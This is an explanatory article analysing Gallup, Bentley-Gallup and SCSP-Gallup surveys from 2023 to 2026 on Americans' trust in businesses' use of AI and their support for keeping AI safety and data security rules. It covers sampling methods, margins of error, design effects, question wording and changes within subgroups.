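# Gallup and Bentley University polling on AI safety rules and trust since 2023

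## Who ran the polls and how they were carried out

Gallup, an American polling company, has run two series of surveys on what US adults think about artificial intelligence (AI), the businesses that use it and the rules that govern it. In one, the share of adults who trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. It then fell to 27% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). In the other, 80% of adults in 2025 wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

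The two results come from separate projects with separate samples. The trust figures come from the Business in Society survey (the Bentley-Gallup survey), which Gallup has run every year since 2022 with Bentley University, a business-oriented university in Massachusetts. The survey has included questions about AI since 2023. The 80% figure comes from a survey Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit concerned with America's position in technology. Gallup and SCSP ran another survey in 2026, and the two are called the SCSP-Gallup surveys.

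### The three organisations and the question of who paid

George Gallup, one of the founders of modern opinion polling, started the company in 1935. It now publishes polls under its own name and sells research and management advice. Its website lists custom survey research and workplace advice on "AI Adoption" alongside survey articles such as Ray's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026). So Gallup has a commercial interest in companies that are adopting AI, as well as a professional interest in measuring public opinion of it.

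Bentley gave its reasons for the project in *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Initiative*, a page on the website of AACSB, an association that accredits business schools. It wrote that it had long promoted the idea of business as a force for good and wanted to know whether the public agreed. The first wave (one year's round of a repeated survey) was called "Force for Good". A steering committee of Bentley academics and staff leads the work. Bentley and Gallup repeat a core set of questions every year and write the rest together around current topics. AI was one of the main topics of the second wave.

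The intended readers are executives. Bentley presented the early findings at a dinner with more than a dozen chief executives from the Boston area, and its *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) is still about how companies can regain consumers' trust. Because Bentley trains managers, it would presumably like to find that Americans think well of business. The low trust figures are mildly reassuring because they go against that wish, although low trust also gives executives a good reason to pay attention to Bentley's research.

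Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded SCSP in 2021 after chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had created. SCSP makes recommendations for keeping the United States competitive in AI and other technologies. The 2025 questionnaire reflected this aim and included questions on whether a global competition for the most advanced AI is under way and how much it matters that the United States has better AI than other countries. Given this aim, SCSP had no obvious reason to want a large majority to favour rules even if they slowed AI development, so it is hard to attribute the 80% result to SCSP's wishes.

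It is less clear who paid for the polls. The reports on the first three Bentley-Gallup waves with AI questions, Gallup (2023), Gallup (2024) and Gallup (2025), use the word "partnered" and don't mention funding. The SCSP project is described in much the same way. Vigers and Lall wrote of a survey "in partnership with" SCSP, and the web page for the following year's survey, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), also uses "partnered". Gallup sells survey research to clients, so Bentley and SCSP may well have paid, but none of these documents confirms it.

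### How the Gallup Panel works

For the Bentley-Gallup survey, Gallup questions members of the Gallup Panel, a group of US adults whom it recruits by random sampling and surveys repeatedly. In reporting the 2025 SCSP-Gallup results, Vigers and Lall also refer readers to Gallup's description of the Panel. Gallup describes the 2026 SCSP-Gallup survey on its web page as a "nationally representative web survey" and does not name the Panel there.

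Gallup has recruited members for its Panel continuously since 2004. It calls random landline and mobile numbers and writes to random postal addresses. People cannot volunteer, and anyone who joins by post has to enter a single-use code. About 10% of the people Gallup approaches typically join (Gallup, 2022). Since about 2012 it has generally taken only one adult from each household. It recruits by telephone every month and by letter three or four times a year, often targeting the letters at groups in which it needs more members, such as households with an adult under 30. Members under 30, Black and Hispanic members, and members with no more than a high-school education are among the most likely to drop out.

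For each survey, Gallup then selects some of the members, most often by drawing a stratified sample. To do this, it divides the Panel into demographic groups, picks people at random within each, and takes more from the groups that tend not to answer. The Panel has about 100,000 members, and Gallup can reach about 80,000 of them by email for a web survey, according to *How Does the Gallup Panel Work?* The chosen members fill in the questionnaire online, without an interviewer, and for most surveys they receive a payment, on average around $5. Gallup expects roughly 40% of them to respond when a 15-minute questionnaire stays open for a week. Each Bentley-Gallup wave since 2023 was open for eight days.

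The answers still need weighting, because the people who respond never quite match the population. Each respondent starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of being selected for the Panel and for the particular survey. Gallup then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population in age, gender, race and ethnicity, education and region. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents, each of its members counts about double. The population figures come from the Current Population Survey, a large monthly household survey by the US Census Bureau. Gallup's standard weighting targets don't include political party, though Gallup may add other adjustments for a particular study.

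Operators of opt-in panels, by contrast, find members through online advertisements or customer lists, and most let people sign up uninvited. *Gallup's Approach to Opt-In Sampling* explains that the usual formulas for sampling error depend on the probability that a given person ends up in the panel, a probability that is unknown for opt-in panels. These panels also attract automated programs that pose as respondents and people who take many surveys for the rewards, some of whom rush through the questions or lie to qualify. Gallup found that opt-in respondents are more likely to answer "yes" and to choose the positive end of a scale, which would be a serious defect in a poll about trust.

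Gallup sells access to its Panel, so it is not a neutral judge of how the Panel compares with opt-in samples. But it has also used opt-in samples for more than a decade, including for some published studies, and it occasionally adds opt-in respondents to a Panel sample to reach a rare group. It promises to disclose when it does this, and the methodology notes for the 2023 and 2024 Bentley-Gallup waves describe only the Panel.

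### Dates, sample sizes and margins

The table lists every wave of both projects, including the 2022 Bentley-Gallup wave, which had no trust question on AI. The sample size for that wave comes from Bentley University's announcement of the first results, and the sample size for the 2026 Bentley-Gallup wave comes from Gallup (2026).

| Wave | Fieldwork | Adults surveyed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
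| Bentley-Gallup 2022 | 8–19 June 2022 | 5,757 | ±1.9 points |
| Bentley-Gallup 2023 | 8–15 May 2023 | 5,458 | ±1.8 points |
| Bentley-Gallup 2024 | 29 April–6 May 2024 | 5,835 | ±2.1 points |
| Bentley-Gallup 2025 | 5–12 May 2025 | 3,007 | ±2.8 points |
| Bentley-Gallup 2026 | 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 | – |
| SCSP-Gallup 2025 | reported as 25 April–5 May 2025 | – | – |
| SCSP-Gallup 2026 | June 2026 | 3,152 | – |

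A dash marks a figure missing from the text of Gallup's web summaries. The margins of error are for percentages near 50%, where they are widest.

### What the margin of error measures

The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. Gallup uses the 95% level. If it could repeat the whole survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the figure it would get by putting the same question to every adult. The formula is

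margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / effective n)

where p is the percentage written as a fraction, so that 50% is 0.5. The number 1.96 is there because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

Weighting makes the effective sample size, or "effective n", smaller than the number of people who answered. Suppose 50 of 100 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other 50 a weight of 1.5. The heavier half largely determines the result, so anything unusual about those 50 people distorts it more than it would if everyone counted equally. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, squares the sum of the weights and divides it by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, the effective sample size is 10,000 / 125 = 80. The 100 respondents give an estimate about as precise as one from 80 people in a simple random sample, in which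 every adult has the same chance of selection and nobody needs a weight. Dividing 100 by 80 gives the design effect, 1.25, which is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance of an estimate. If the design effect is known, dividing the number of respondents by it gives the effective sample size.

Gallup does not print the design effects of the Bentley-Gallup waves, but anyone can recover them from the margins. The 3,007 respondents of 2025 would have a margin of about ±1.8 points if they were a simple random sample. Gallup gives ±2.8, with the design effect included. Turning the formula round yields

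effective n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.028² ≈ 1,225

so the 3,007 people carry the information of about 1,225 people from a simple random sample, and the design effect is about 2.45. Because Gallup rounds its margins to a tenth of a point, the true effective size could be anywhere from about 1,180 to 1,270. As a check, the same 1,225 gives a margin of ±1.7 points for percentages around 10% or 90%, which is what Gallup printed.

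The 2024 wave had a wider margin of error than the 2023 wave, despite having nearly 400 more respondents, because its effective sample size was smaller (about 2,180, against about 2,960). The design effect must therefore have risen from roughly 1.8 to 2.7, evidently because the 2024 answers needed heavier weighting or came from a less even sample. If the design effect of the 2026 Bentley-Gallup wave were between those two values, its margin of error would be between ±2.3 and ±2.8 points.

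The change between two waves has a larger margin of error than either wave's figure, because both figures contain chance error. For independent samples, the margin for the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Between 2023 and 2025, that is √(1.8² + 2.8²), or about 3.3 points, for answers near 50%. It is somewhat smaller for answers further from 50%, such as the trust figures.

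Margins of error are even wider for subgroups. Gallup notes this in its Bentley-Gallup reports without giving numbers, but a group that supplied a fifth of the effective sample in 2025 would have a margin of about ±6 points. Other pollsters publish subgroup margins, including AP-NORC (2026), a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. Its September 2026 poll had a margin of ±2.9 points for all 2,140 adults, ±4.3 for Democrats, ±4.7 for Republicans and ±6.6 for the 405 people who belonged to neither party. A five-point shift among young adults or independents can easily be noise in a survey of this size.

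The margins of error account only for chance. Gallup warns in its 2023 and 2024 reports that question wording and "practical difficulties in conducting surveys" can also introduce error or bias. Because the formula doesn't include wording, a leading question put to the same 3,007 people would have the same ±2.8-point margin as a neutral one.

It also does not cover non-response, which is considerable. If about 10% of the people Gallup approaches join the Panel and about 40% of members answer a given survey, only about 4% of those approached end up in the results, before counting members who drop out. Weighting corrects the imbalance only in the traits that Gallup weights on. People who are wary of technology may be less willing than others of the same age and education to join a panel that works mostly online. The sample would then contain too few of them and probably overstate trust in AI.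 Using a web questionnaire adds to this concern because it leaves out adults who are not online. Gallup can reach such members by post or telephone, and in its answers about the Panel it stresses that they are important when a survey's subject may be related to internet use, as attitudes to AI very likely are.

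## Trust in businesses' use of AI, surveyed each spring from 2023 to 2026

Gallup has asked the same three questions about AI in every Bentley-Gallup survey since 2023. The trust question is "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Respondents choose "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", and Gallup usually reports the first two together as trust. Gallup also asks whether AI does more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm, and whether it will increase, have no effect on, or decrease the number of US jobs over the next ten years.

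### What the trust question measures

The word "businesses" covers a corner shop with a chatbot on its website as well as the companies that develop AI. In the 2023 wave, Gallup found that 85% of Americans saw small businesses as having a positive effect on people's lives, while 42% thought so of large ones. Respondents may therefore answer differently depending on whether they picture a local garage or Google, so the results can't be read as a measure of trust in AI developers.

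Gallup also doesn't define "responsibly", and respondents' interpretations presumably differ at least as much as those of Bentley's own professors. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, connected trust with reliability in Tech Brew's *Americans side-eye AI in new Gallup poll* (2023), comparing AI to a doctor who is usually very clever but occasionally says something stupid. Marco Marabelli, a professor of computer information systems, wrote in 2024 about algorithms that perpetuate discrimination, and in 2026 about jobs and the electricity and water that data centres use.

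The reported scale has no neutral answer, so people without a firm view have to lean toward trust or distrust. Many would probably choose a middle option if they had one. At least half of respondents have chosen "equal amounts" on the harm question in every wave, and Ray reported that 32% were neutral when Gallup offered a neutral answer in a 2026 question about advertisements made with AI. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) uses the same four answers to measure trust in AI brands but adds "Don't know / No opinion". With such an option, Gallup would probably have found less trust and less distrust. The most common answer to its question has always been the mild "not much", so a headline that 77% "don't trust" businesses combines slight doubt with complete distrust.

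### The results of the four waves

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| Trust businesses "not at all" | 38% | 33% | 28% | 31% |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| AI does equal amounts of both | 50% | 56% | 57% | 52% |
| AI does more good than harm | 10% | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

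The 2026 figure for "not at all" is less reliable than the others. It comes from Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops as concern over job losses* (2026), an article on a Turkish news site that gets two other comparisons with earlier surveys wrong. The figure is plausible because it would leave 42% answering "not much", in line with the 41% to 44% of earlier years.

People's answers to the three questions are closely related. In 2024, 55% of those who thought AI did more harm than good had no trust at all in businesses' use of it, compared with 16% of those who thought it did more good than harm. Those who saw more harm were also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (88% compared with 59%).

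### Which changes are larger than chance

The margin of error for a change in trust combines the chance error of both waves. The effective sample sizes were about 2,960 in 2023, 2,180 in 2024, 1,225 in 2025, and 1,330 in 2026, assuming the 2026 design effect was the same as in 2025. In each calculation below, the two fractions under the square root are the variances of the two waves' estimates.

| Waves | Change in trust | Calculation | Margin |
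|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | +2 points | 1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 / 2,960 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 2,180) | ±2.3 points |
| 2024 to 2025 | +8 points | 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 2,180 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 1,225) | ±3.1 points |
| 2025 to 2026 | −4 points | 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 1,225 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,330) | ±3.5 points |

The rise in 2024 could easily be chance. The rise in 2025 is more than twice its margin and is almost certainly real. The fall in 2026 only just exceeds its margin, and might not do so before rounding. If the unrounded figures were 30.6% and 27.4%, the fall would be 3.2 points. Using the design effect of 2023 or 2024 would change the margin only to about 3.3 or 3.6 points. Trust probably fell, but Gallup was right to write that it had "edged downward". It was still six points higher than in 2023, well outside the margin of ±2.8.

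The calculation treats the waves as independent samples, but all of them come from the Gallup Panel, so some members will have answered two years in a row. There can't be many of these members, because each wave has a few thousand respondents drawn from about 80,000 reachable members. If they repeat their earlier answers, the margin of error for the change would be slightly narrower. A bias that stays the same from year to year, such as a shortage of people wary of technology, would distort the level of trust measured each year but largely cancel out of the changes between years.

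The two main measures improved in different years during what Gallup called "two years of improving attitudes" before 2026. The share seeing more harm than good fell by nine points in 2024, well beyond the ±2.6-point margin of error, and didn't change in 2025. Trust showed a clear rise only in 2025. The share answering "not at all" fits Gallup's description better, because it fell by five points in each year, more than the margin of error both times. In 2024, some people seem to have moved from "not at all" to "not much", which Gallup doesn't count as trust.

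Expectations about jobs never improved by more than chance could explain. The share of Americans who were pessimistic about jobs fell two points in 2025, which was within the margin of error, and then rose six points (±3.3) in 2026. The clearest change in 2026 was in the share who said AI does more harm than good, which rose eight points (±3.7), almost to its 2023 level. Americans were then about as negative about AI in general as they had been in 2023, but still somewhat more trusting of the businesses that use it.

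### Younger adults and Republicans

Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. It had already risen nine points in 2025, when the national figure did not change. If people under 30 are about a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen by about two points that year.

The age pattern reversed over the four waves. In 2023, the youngest adults were less negative than the public as a whole, and 47% of those aged 45 to 59 saw more harm than good. In 2024, every older group became less negative by at least seven points. By 2025, the youngest adults were the most negative.

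Young adults' trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20% in 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. If young adults made up a fifth of the effective sample, the margins of error for these changes are about eight points, so both changes are probably real. The ten-point fall would then account for about two points of the four-point national decline. Trust among everyone else would have fallen by only about 2.5 points, which could be chance. By contrast, negative views on the harm question increased in every age group.

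In an explanation published by Bentley University, Marabelli said that students and young professionals fear for their future if companies use AI in place of people, and that the young care more about the environment. The fear about jobs fits the 2026 results. The share of 18-to-29-year-olds expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% that year, and the share expecting it to create them fell from 14% to 5%. But it doesn't fit 2025 well. Fewer young adults expected job losses that year than in 2023 (62%, down from 66%), yet more of them thought AI harmful, so something other than jobs must have started the shift. Concern about the environment is a possibility, but the three questions don't cover the environment, so they can't test this.

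Republicans were the most trusting political group in 2026, but their trust also fell the most, from 41% to 35%. This six-point fall is weaker evidence of a real shift in opinion than the change among young people. If Republicans made up three in ten of the effective sample, the margin of error for the change would be about seven points. The largest of several subgroup changes is also more likely to be exaggerated by chance.

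### Concern about particular uses of AI

Gallup asked in 2024 and 2025 how concerned people were about six uses of AI. Majorities were somewhat or extremely concerned about all six in both years. In 2024, 85% were concerned about AI in hiring decisions, 83% about AI driving vehicles and 80% about AI recommending medical advice. Each of these figures was two points lower in 2025, a change within the margin of error. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose by eight points over the same year. People apparently became more willing to trust businesses with AI in general, but not much less concerned about specific uses such as hiring.

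Helping students with homework worried people least, though about two-thirds of adults were concerned about it in 2024. In 2025, 56% of adults under 30 were concerned about this use, compared with 65% to 78% in the older age groups.

Views of what AI can do improved between 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI worse than a person fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, mostly because more people thought it about as good as a person. Giansiracusa said in 2023 that the technology had to become more reliable, which suggests that concern should fall as these ratings improve. Trust was higher in 2026 than in 2023, but the share seeing more harm than good was practically the same, so some of the objection to AI must be about something other than poor performance.

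### Whether transparency would reduce concern

The 2024 survey asked what businesses could do to "most reduce Americans' concerns" about AI and let respondents pick up to two items from a list. Being transparent about the use of AI in business practices drew 57%, and no other item drew more than 34%, according to Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Bentley and Gallup concluded that companies should be open about how they use AI, and Gallup added that transparency might do more for businesses than educating the public about AI.

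The result is good evidence of which item people preferred, but poor evidence that transparency would reduce concern. The question is worded as if at least one item on the list would help, and it is about the concerns of Americans in general, which a respondent might not share. Someone may also have picked transparency only because the other items seemed even less useful. Bentley University's *Americans don’t trust the way businesses use AI* nevertheless reports the result as 57% who would themselves be less concerned if businesses were transparent.

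People are also not very good at predicting how they would react to information they haven't seen. Telling people that software screens their job applications might reassure some and alarm others, especially as 85% of adults were concerned about AI in hiring. Unlike the 2024 question, an experiment could settle this by giving a random half of respondents a company's account of its AI use and then asking everyone the trust question. Möhlmann, a Bentley professor of computer information systems, made a more cautious claim than the page's headline, writing that transparency "could play a key role" in easing concern.

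### Whether familiarity leads to trust

Two professors linked the rise in trust by 2025 to people's experience with AI. In Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*, Möhlmann wrote that growing exposure and use seemed to be fostering trust. Giansiracusa called the "50% increase" since 2023 remarkable and named firsthand experience as one likely cause, along with better technology and more examples of useful applications. The 50% figure is correct as a proportion, but the increase was ten percentage points from a low start.

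In 2023 he had attributed distrust to experience, saying that people who tried ChatGPT could see how foolish it sometimes was. The two remarks are compatible if the tools improved in between. But if experience can explain both low trust and rising trust, the trend alone is not evidence that experience is the cause.

The 2024 survey allows a more direct comparison because it asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI. Those who said they knew more were generally less concerned. Even so, nearly seven in ten of the "extremely knowledgeable" had little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, compared with 77% of all adults. They were more likely than the public to see more good than harm (22% against 13%), but equally likely to see more harm than good (31%). This group was 9% of adults, so its figures have margins of error of about six points. Liking AI may also lead people to know more about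 it, since it gives them more reason to read about it and use it.

In 2026, 70% of adults called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup contrasted this rise with cooling attitudes, but the comparison mixes different periods. Although trust fell between 2025 and 2026, it rose overall from 23% in 2024 to 27% in 2026. The share seeing more harm than good also rose over those two years, from 31% to 39%, so attitudes warmed on one question and cooled on the other as familiarity grew.

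Möhlmann's explanation fits the youngest adults less well. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that they were the age group most likely to use AI in November 2025, when 73% of them used it at least occasionally in their personal lives. Six months later, the Bentley-Gallup survey recorded the sharp fall in their trust. Young people who use AI may still trust businesses more than those who avoid it, but the group as a whole became more distrustful despite its widespread use of AI.

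The opposite theory appeared in the summer of 2026 in the headline of Wilkins (2026), *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, which linked Americans' growing familiarity with AI to their increasingly negative views. Two national trends can't show that learning about AI turns a person against it, because the people who learned more may not be the people whose views changed. Well-informed people could also be less worried than others every year while worry rises among everybody. Gallup could in principle test both theories much better by comparing the same people's answers in two waves, since the Gallup Panel keeps its members for years.

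The rise in knowledge is also in some doubt. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 45% of adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in March 2026, compared with 47% in April 2025. Self-rated knowledge therefore may not have risen during the year in which trust fell in the Bentley-Gallup survey. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that 59% of adults said they understood the basics of AI, up from 50% in late 2024, but that respondents correctly judged only 48% of a set of statements about it. Daily users felt far more confident but scored 49%. The Rutgers survey used an opt-in sample, so its percentages may not match the public's, but the gap between confidence and knowledge is large enough to make self-ratings a weak measure of what people have learned.

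### Whether trust in AI follows the general view of business

A simpler possibility is that people answer the trust question largely according to what they think of business. The share who see businesses as having a positive effect on people's lives was 63% in 2023 and 2024, 65% in 2025 and 61% in 2026, so it peaked in the same year as trust in businesses' use of AI. The party pattern is also consistent with this. In 2025, 57% of Republicans trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, compared with 39% of both Democrats and independents.

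In 2025 positive views of business rose by two points while trust in businesses' use of AI rose by eight, so a better opinion of business can explain only a small part of that increase. The explanation works better for 2026, when both measures fell by four points. Gallup also found that trust in businesses to act in society's best interest fell from 43% to 41%.

Opinion of the federal government worsened at the same time. The share who don't trust it to act in society's interest rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who think it effective at improving people's lives fell from 51% to 43%, the latter figure from Bentley University's *Business in Society Report*. Part of the fall in trust in businesses' use of AI may therefore reflect a poorer opinion of large institutions in general. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because answers to the harm and jobs questions, which don't mention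 businesses or the government, also became clearly more negative in 2026.

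## The 2025 question on keeping safety rules or developing AI faster

In the 2025 SCSP-Gallup survey, Gallup asked adults a trade-off question about what the government should do about AI. Eighty percent said it should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", "even if it means developing AI ...". Nine percent said it should give priority to developing AI "as quickly as possible", even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. The survey used a different sample from the Bentley-Gallup survey, whose three yearly AI questions don't cover what the government should do.

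Vigers and Lall report that majorities of every political group chose rules: 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents. The survey had 3,128 respondents, according to *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025), an article for Candid, which provides information about US non-profits. Even with a design effect as large as that of the 2025 Bentley-Gallup wave, the margin of error for the 80% would be only about ±2.2 points, so chance can't explain the majority. The meaning of the 80% depends much more on the question's wording than on sampling error.

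### What people were choosing between

The word "maintain" implies that the rules already exist. The United States had no general federal law on AI safety in the spring of 2025, so it is unclear which rules respondents had in mind. Some may have thought of privacy laws or their own state's rules, and many probably thought of nothing in particular. The word also presents rules as the status quo, which usually increases support for an answer, because people are often more reluctant to give up a protection than eager to gain one. If Gallup had asked a random half of the sample whether the government should "introduce" rules, the difference between the halves would have shown how much the choice of word affected the answers.

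The question also combines AI safety with data security. Someone with only one of these concerns still has a good reason to choose rules, such as a person who worries about stolen medical records but has never thought about whether an AI system might behave dangerously. The result doesn't show how many people had each concern, and data security is probably the more familiar one.

The length of the delay is also vague. "More slowly" could mean a product that arrives a month late or a cure that arrives ten years late, and a respondent who would accept a month might well refuse ten years. Because the condition begins with "even if", people could also choose rules while believing that rules wouldn't slow anything down. It would therefore be wrong to report that 80% of Americans want AI development to slow down, since they only accepted a possible delay.

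The 80% isn't evidence of support for a pause or a ban, since neither answer involved stopping development. It also doesn't measure support for a new law or for any particular safety test. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that the poll "did not explore which specific AI rules" people want to keep. There was also no answer for people who wanted stricter rules, and most of them presumably chose "maintain" as the closest option, so the 80% can't be read as satisfaction with the existing rules either.

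The question still has strengths. It gives a drawback for each answer in nearly the same words, while many questions about regulation mention no drawback. Respondents had to choose between two policies, so a tendency to agree with pollsters couldn't inflate the result. They could also say they were unsure. If every unsure respondent had chosen speed, rules would still have led by 80% to 20%.

In the same survey, Gallup also offered a range of AI policies, and only 17% of respondents supported reducing regulation, Uchida reports. The other 83% did not necessarily oppose it, since even the most popular policy, training and education for workers, drew just 41%. But reducing regulation was less popular than tax incentives for AI companies (23%) and much less popular than more government money for AI research (40%). Still, 17% is nearly double the 9% who chose speed in the trade-off question,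 perhaps because cutting "regulation" sounds better than cutting rules for safety and data security.

### Rules and competition with other countries

In the survey, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% favored keeping safety rules, at least 59% of adults (80 + 79 − 100) must have held both views. They either saw no conflict between rules and a US lead or were willing to put the lead at some risk.

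Respondents favored safety rules even though only 12% thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries on AI, while 22% thought it was falling behind, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 32% were unsure. On how the country should develop AI, 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a smaller group of close allies and 14% preferred working independently. The parties differed far more on this than on rules, with 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans favoring the broad coalition.

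The 79% who thought a US lead important include people with strong and weak opinions. Only 26% of adults under 30 thought it "very important", compared with 64% of those aged 65 and over. Many people evidently like the idea of a lead without feeling strongly about it, which makes it less surprising that they would accept slower development.

However, the trade-off question doesn't mention other countries, and the survey contains evidence that mentioning them can change people's answers. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% supported and 48% opposed US development of autonomous weapons that use AI. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. If the trade-off question had said that slower development might let China take the lead, probably fewer than 80%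 would have chosen rules. The effect might be smaller than it was for weapons, where a rival's progress is a direct military threat. Even if support for rules fell by 16 points, as opposition to the weapons did, it would still be 64%.

### Who should write the rules and test the systems

People who support AI rules don't necessarily want the government to write them. Asked who should create rules for private companies that develop AI, 54% of adults chose the US government, 53% said companies should work together on a shared set, and only 16% would let each company create its own. These figures total 123%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer.

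In the trade-off question, 80% of adults chose having the government maintain rules, but only 54% wanted it to create rules for AI companies. So at least 26% of adults, about a third of those who chose rules, chose the first without wanting the second. Some of them may have wanted the government to enforce standards that industry had written. Others may have paid more attention to "safety" and "data security" than to who would be responsible. Either way, 54% is the better figure for support for federal regulation of AI companies.

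Vigers and Lall also write that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety and security "should be subject to rules and regulations", but they don't explain how they calculated this. Most likely, 97% chose at least one of the possible rule-makers, and the other 3% said there should be no rules or gave no answer. If so, between 13% and 26% of adults chose more than one rule-maker. The 97% would also include people who only wanted each company to write its own rules, which many supporters of regulation wouldn't count as regulation. Excluding everyone who chose that answer would still leave at least 81% who wanted rules from the government or from companies acting together.

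Because 97% of respondents agreed that AI should be subject to some rules, at least two-thirds of the 9% who preferred speed must have agreed too. Most of that 9% therefore wanted fewer rules if rules got in the way of progress, rather than no rules at all.

Opinion was clearer on who should test AI systems for safety before release. Most people (72%) chose independent experts, while 48% chose the government and 37% chose the companies themselves. People could again choose more than one answer, and many who accepted testing by companies presumably wanted outsiders to check the results. More than twice as many people would let companies test their own systems as would let them write their own rules. The question did not cover what should happen after a bad result. Someone could want independent tests with published findings without wanting anyone to have the power to block a system's release.

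### Trust in AI and support for rules

The SCSP-Gallup survey also included a question about trust in AI itself, rather than in the businesses that use it. Just 2% of adults fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and 29% trusted it somewhat. Another 40% distrusted it somewhat and 20% fully. The combined 31% who trusted AI equals the share who trusted businesses to use it responsibly in the 2025 Bentley-Gallup wave, but the match is a coincidence, because the figures come from different questions and samples. A person might think a hiring program is biased but trust a local employer not to rely on it.

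Vigers and Lall connect the preference for rules with this low trust. Among people who favoured rules, 30% trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who favoured speed. Only about 280 people favoured speed, so the 56% has a margin of error of at least ±6 points, and perhaps ±9, but the 26-point gap is still too large to be chance.

But support for rules had little to do with trust in AI, since about 77% of the adults who trusted AI favoured rules, compared with 80% of all adults. If 30% of the people who favoured rules trusted AI, then 24% of all adults (30% of 80%) both trusted it and favoured rules. Dividing this by the 31% who trusted AI gives 77%. The same method gives the other figures in the table, which are approximate because Gallup rounds its results.

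| Answer to the trade-off question | Among adults who trusted AI | Among all other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain rules | 77% | 81% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 16% | 6% |
| Unsure | 6% | 13% |

People who trusted AI were nearly three times as likely as others to prefer faster development, but more than three-quarters of them still chose safety rules. If everyone else had answered as they did, support for rules would have fallen only from 80% to about 77%. Distrust may help explain who preferred speed, but it can't explain why the majority for rules was so large. Many people seem to want safety rules even if they trust AI.

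The association doesn't show whether one opinion causes the other. Distrust of AI might lead people to want rules, or people who want fast development for other reasons, such as economic growth, might come to think better of AI. Using AI could also influence both opinions, since 46% of users trusted it, compared with 23% of non-users, and people who use it at work may also want better versions sooner. General enthusiasm for new technology could also influence both.

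The same difficulty applies to the survey report's own conclusion, quoted by Uchida, that the higher trust among users "suggests that greater adoption may build public confidence" over time. Adoption might have that effect, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to start using it.

### The 2026 follow-up

Gallup and SCSP ran their next survey in June 2026, with 3,152 adults. Gallup's summary covers AI use, trust, training and economic expectations, but gives no new result for the trade-off question. The 80% is therefore a single measurement from spring 2025 and can't show whether support for rules is growing or shrinking. People gave more negative answers in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, which makes a large fall in support seem unlikely, but that survey asked different questions of a different sample.

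The new survey offers a modest test of the idea that using AI builds trust. Use of AI and self-reported knowledge of it had both increased significantly since 2025, while trust was still low and "largely unchanged", but this is only weak evidence against the idea. If the share of adults who use AI had risen by ten points, and every new user had become as trusting as existing users, trust among all adults would have risen by only about 2.3 points (a tenth of the 23-point gap between users and non-users). Gallup could easily have missed a rise that small, because even two simple random samples of this size would have a margin of error of about ±2.3 points for the change.

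The share calling themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% to 68%. The increase is well beyond what chance would explain and is evidence against the flat result Quinnipiac recorded over roughly the same year, although Quinnipiac's wording set a higher bar. Meanwhile, optimism about AI's effects on jobs, productivity and the economy declined. Views were already mixed in 2025, when 62% expected AI to raise productivity at work but 61% expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created.

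### How the result was used in public

Vigers and Lall's Gallup article about the trade-off result accurately describes both halves of the choice. Its headline, that Americans "prioritize" AI safety and data security, is slightly broader than the question. People preferred rules to speed, but Gallup didn't ask them to rank safety against benefits such as cheaper services or better medical care. The article's conclusion that majorities favour government regulation is correct, but it rests on the 54% who wanted the government to write rules, not on the 80%.

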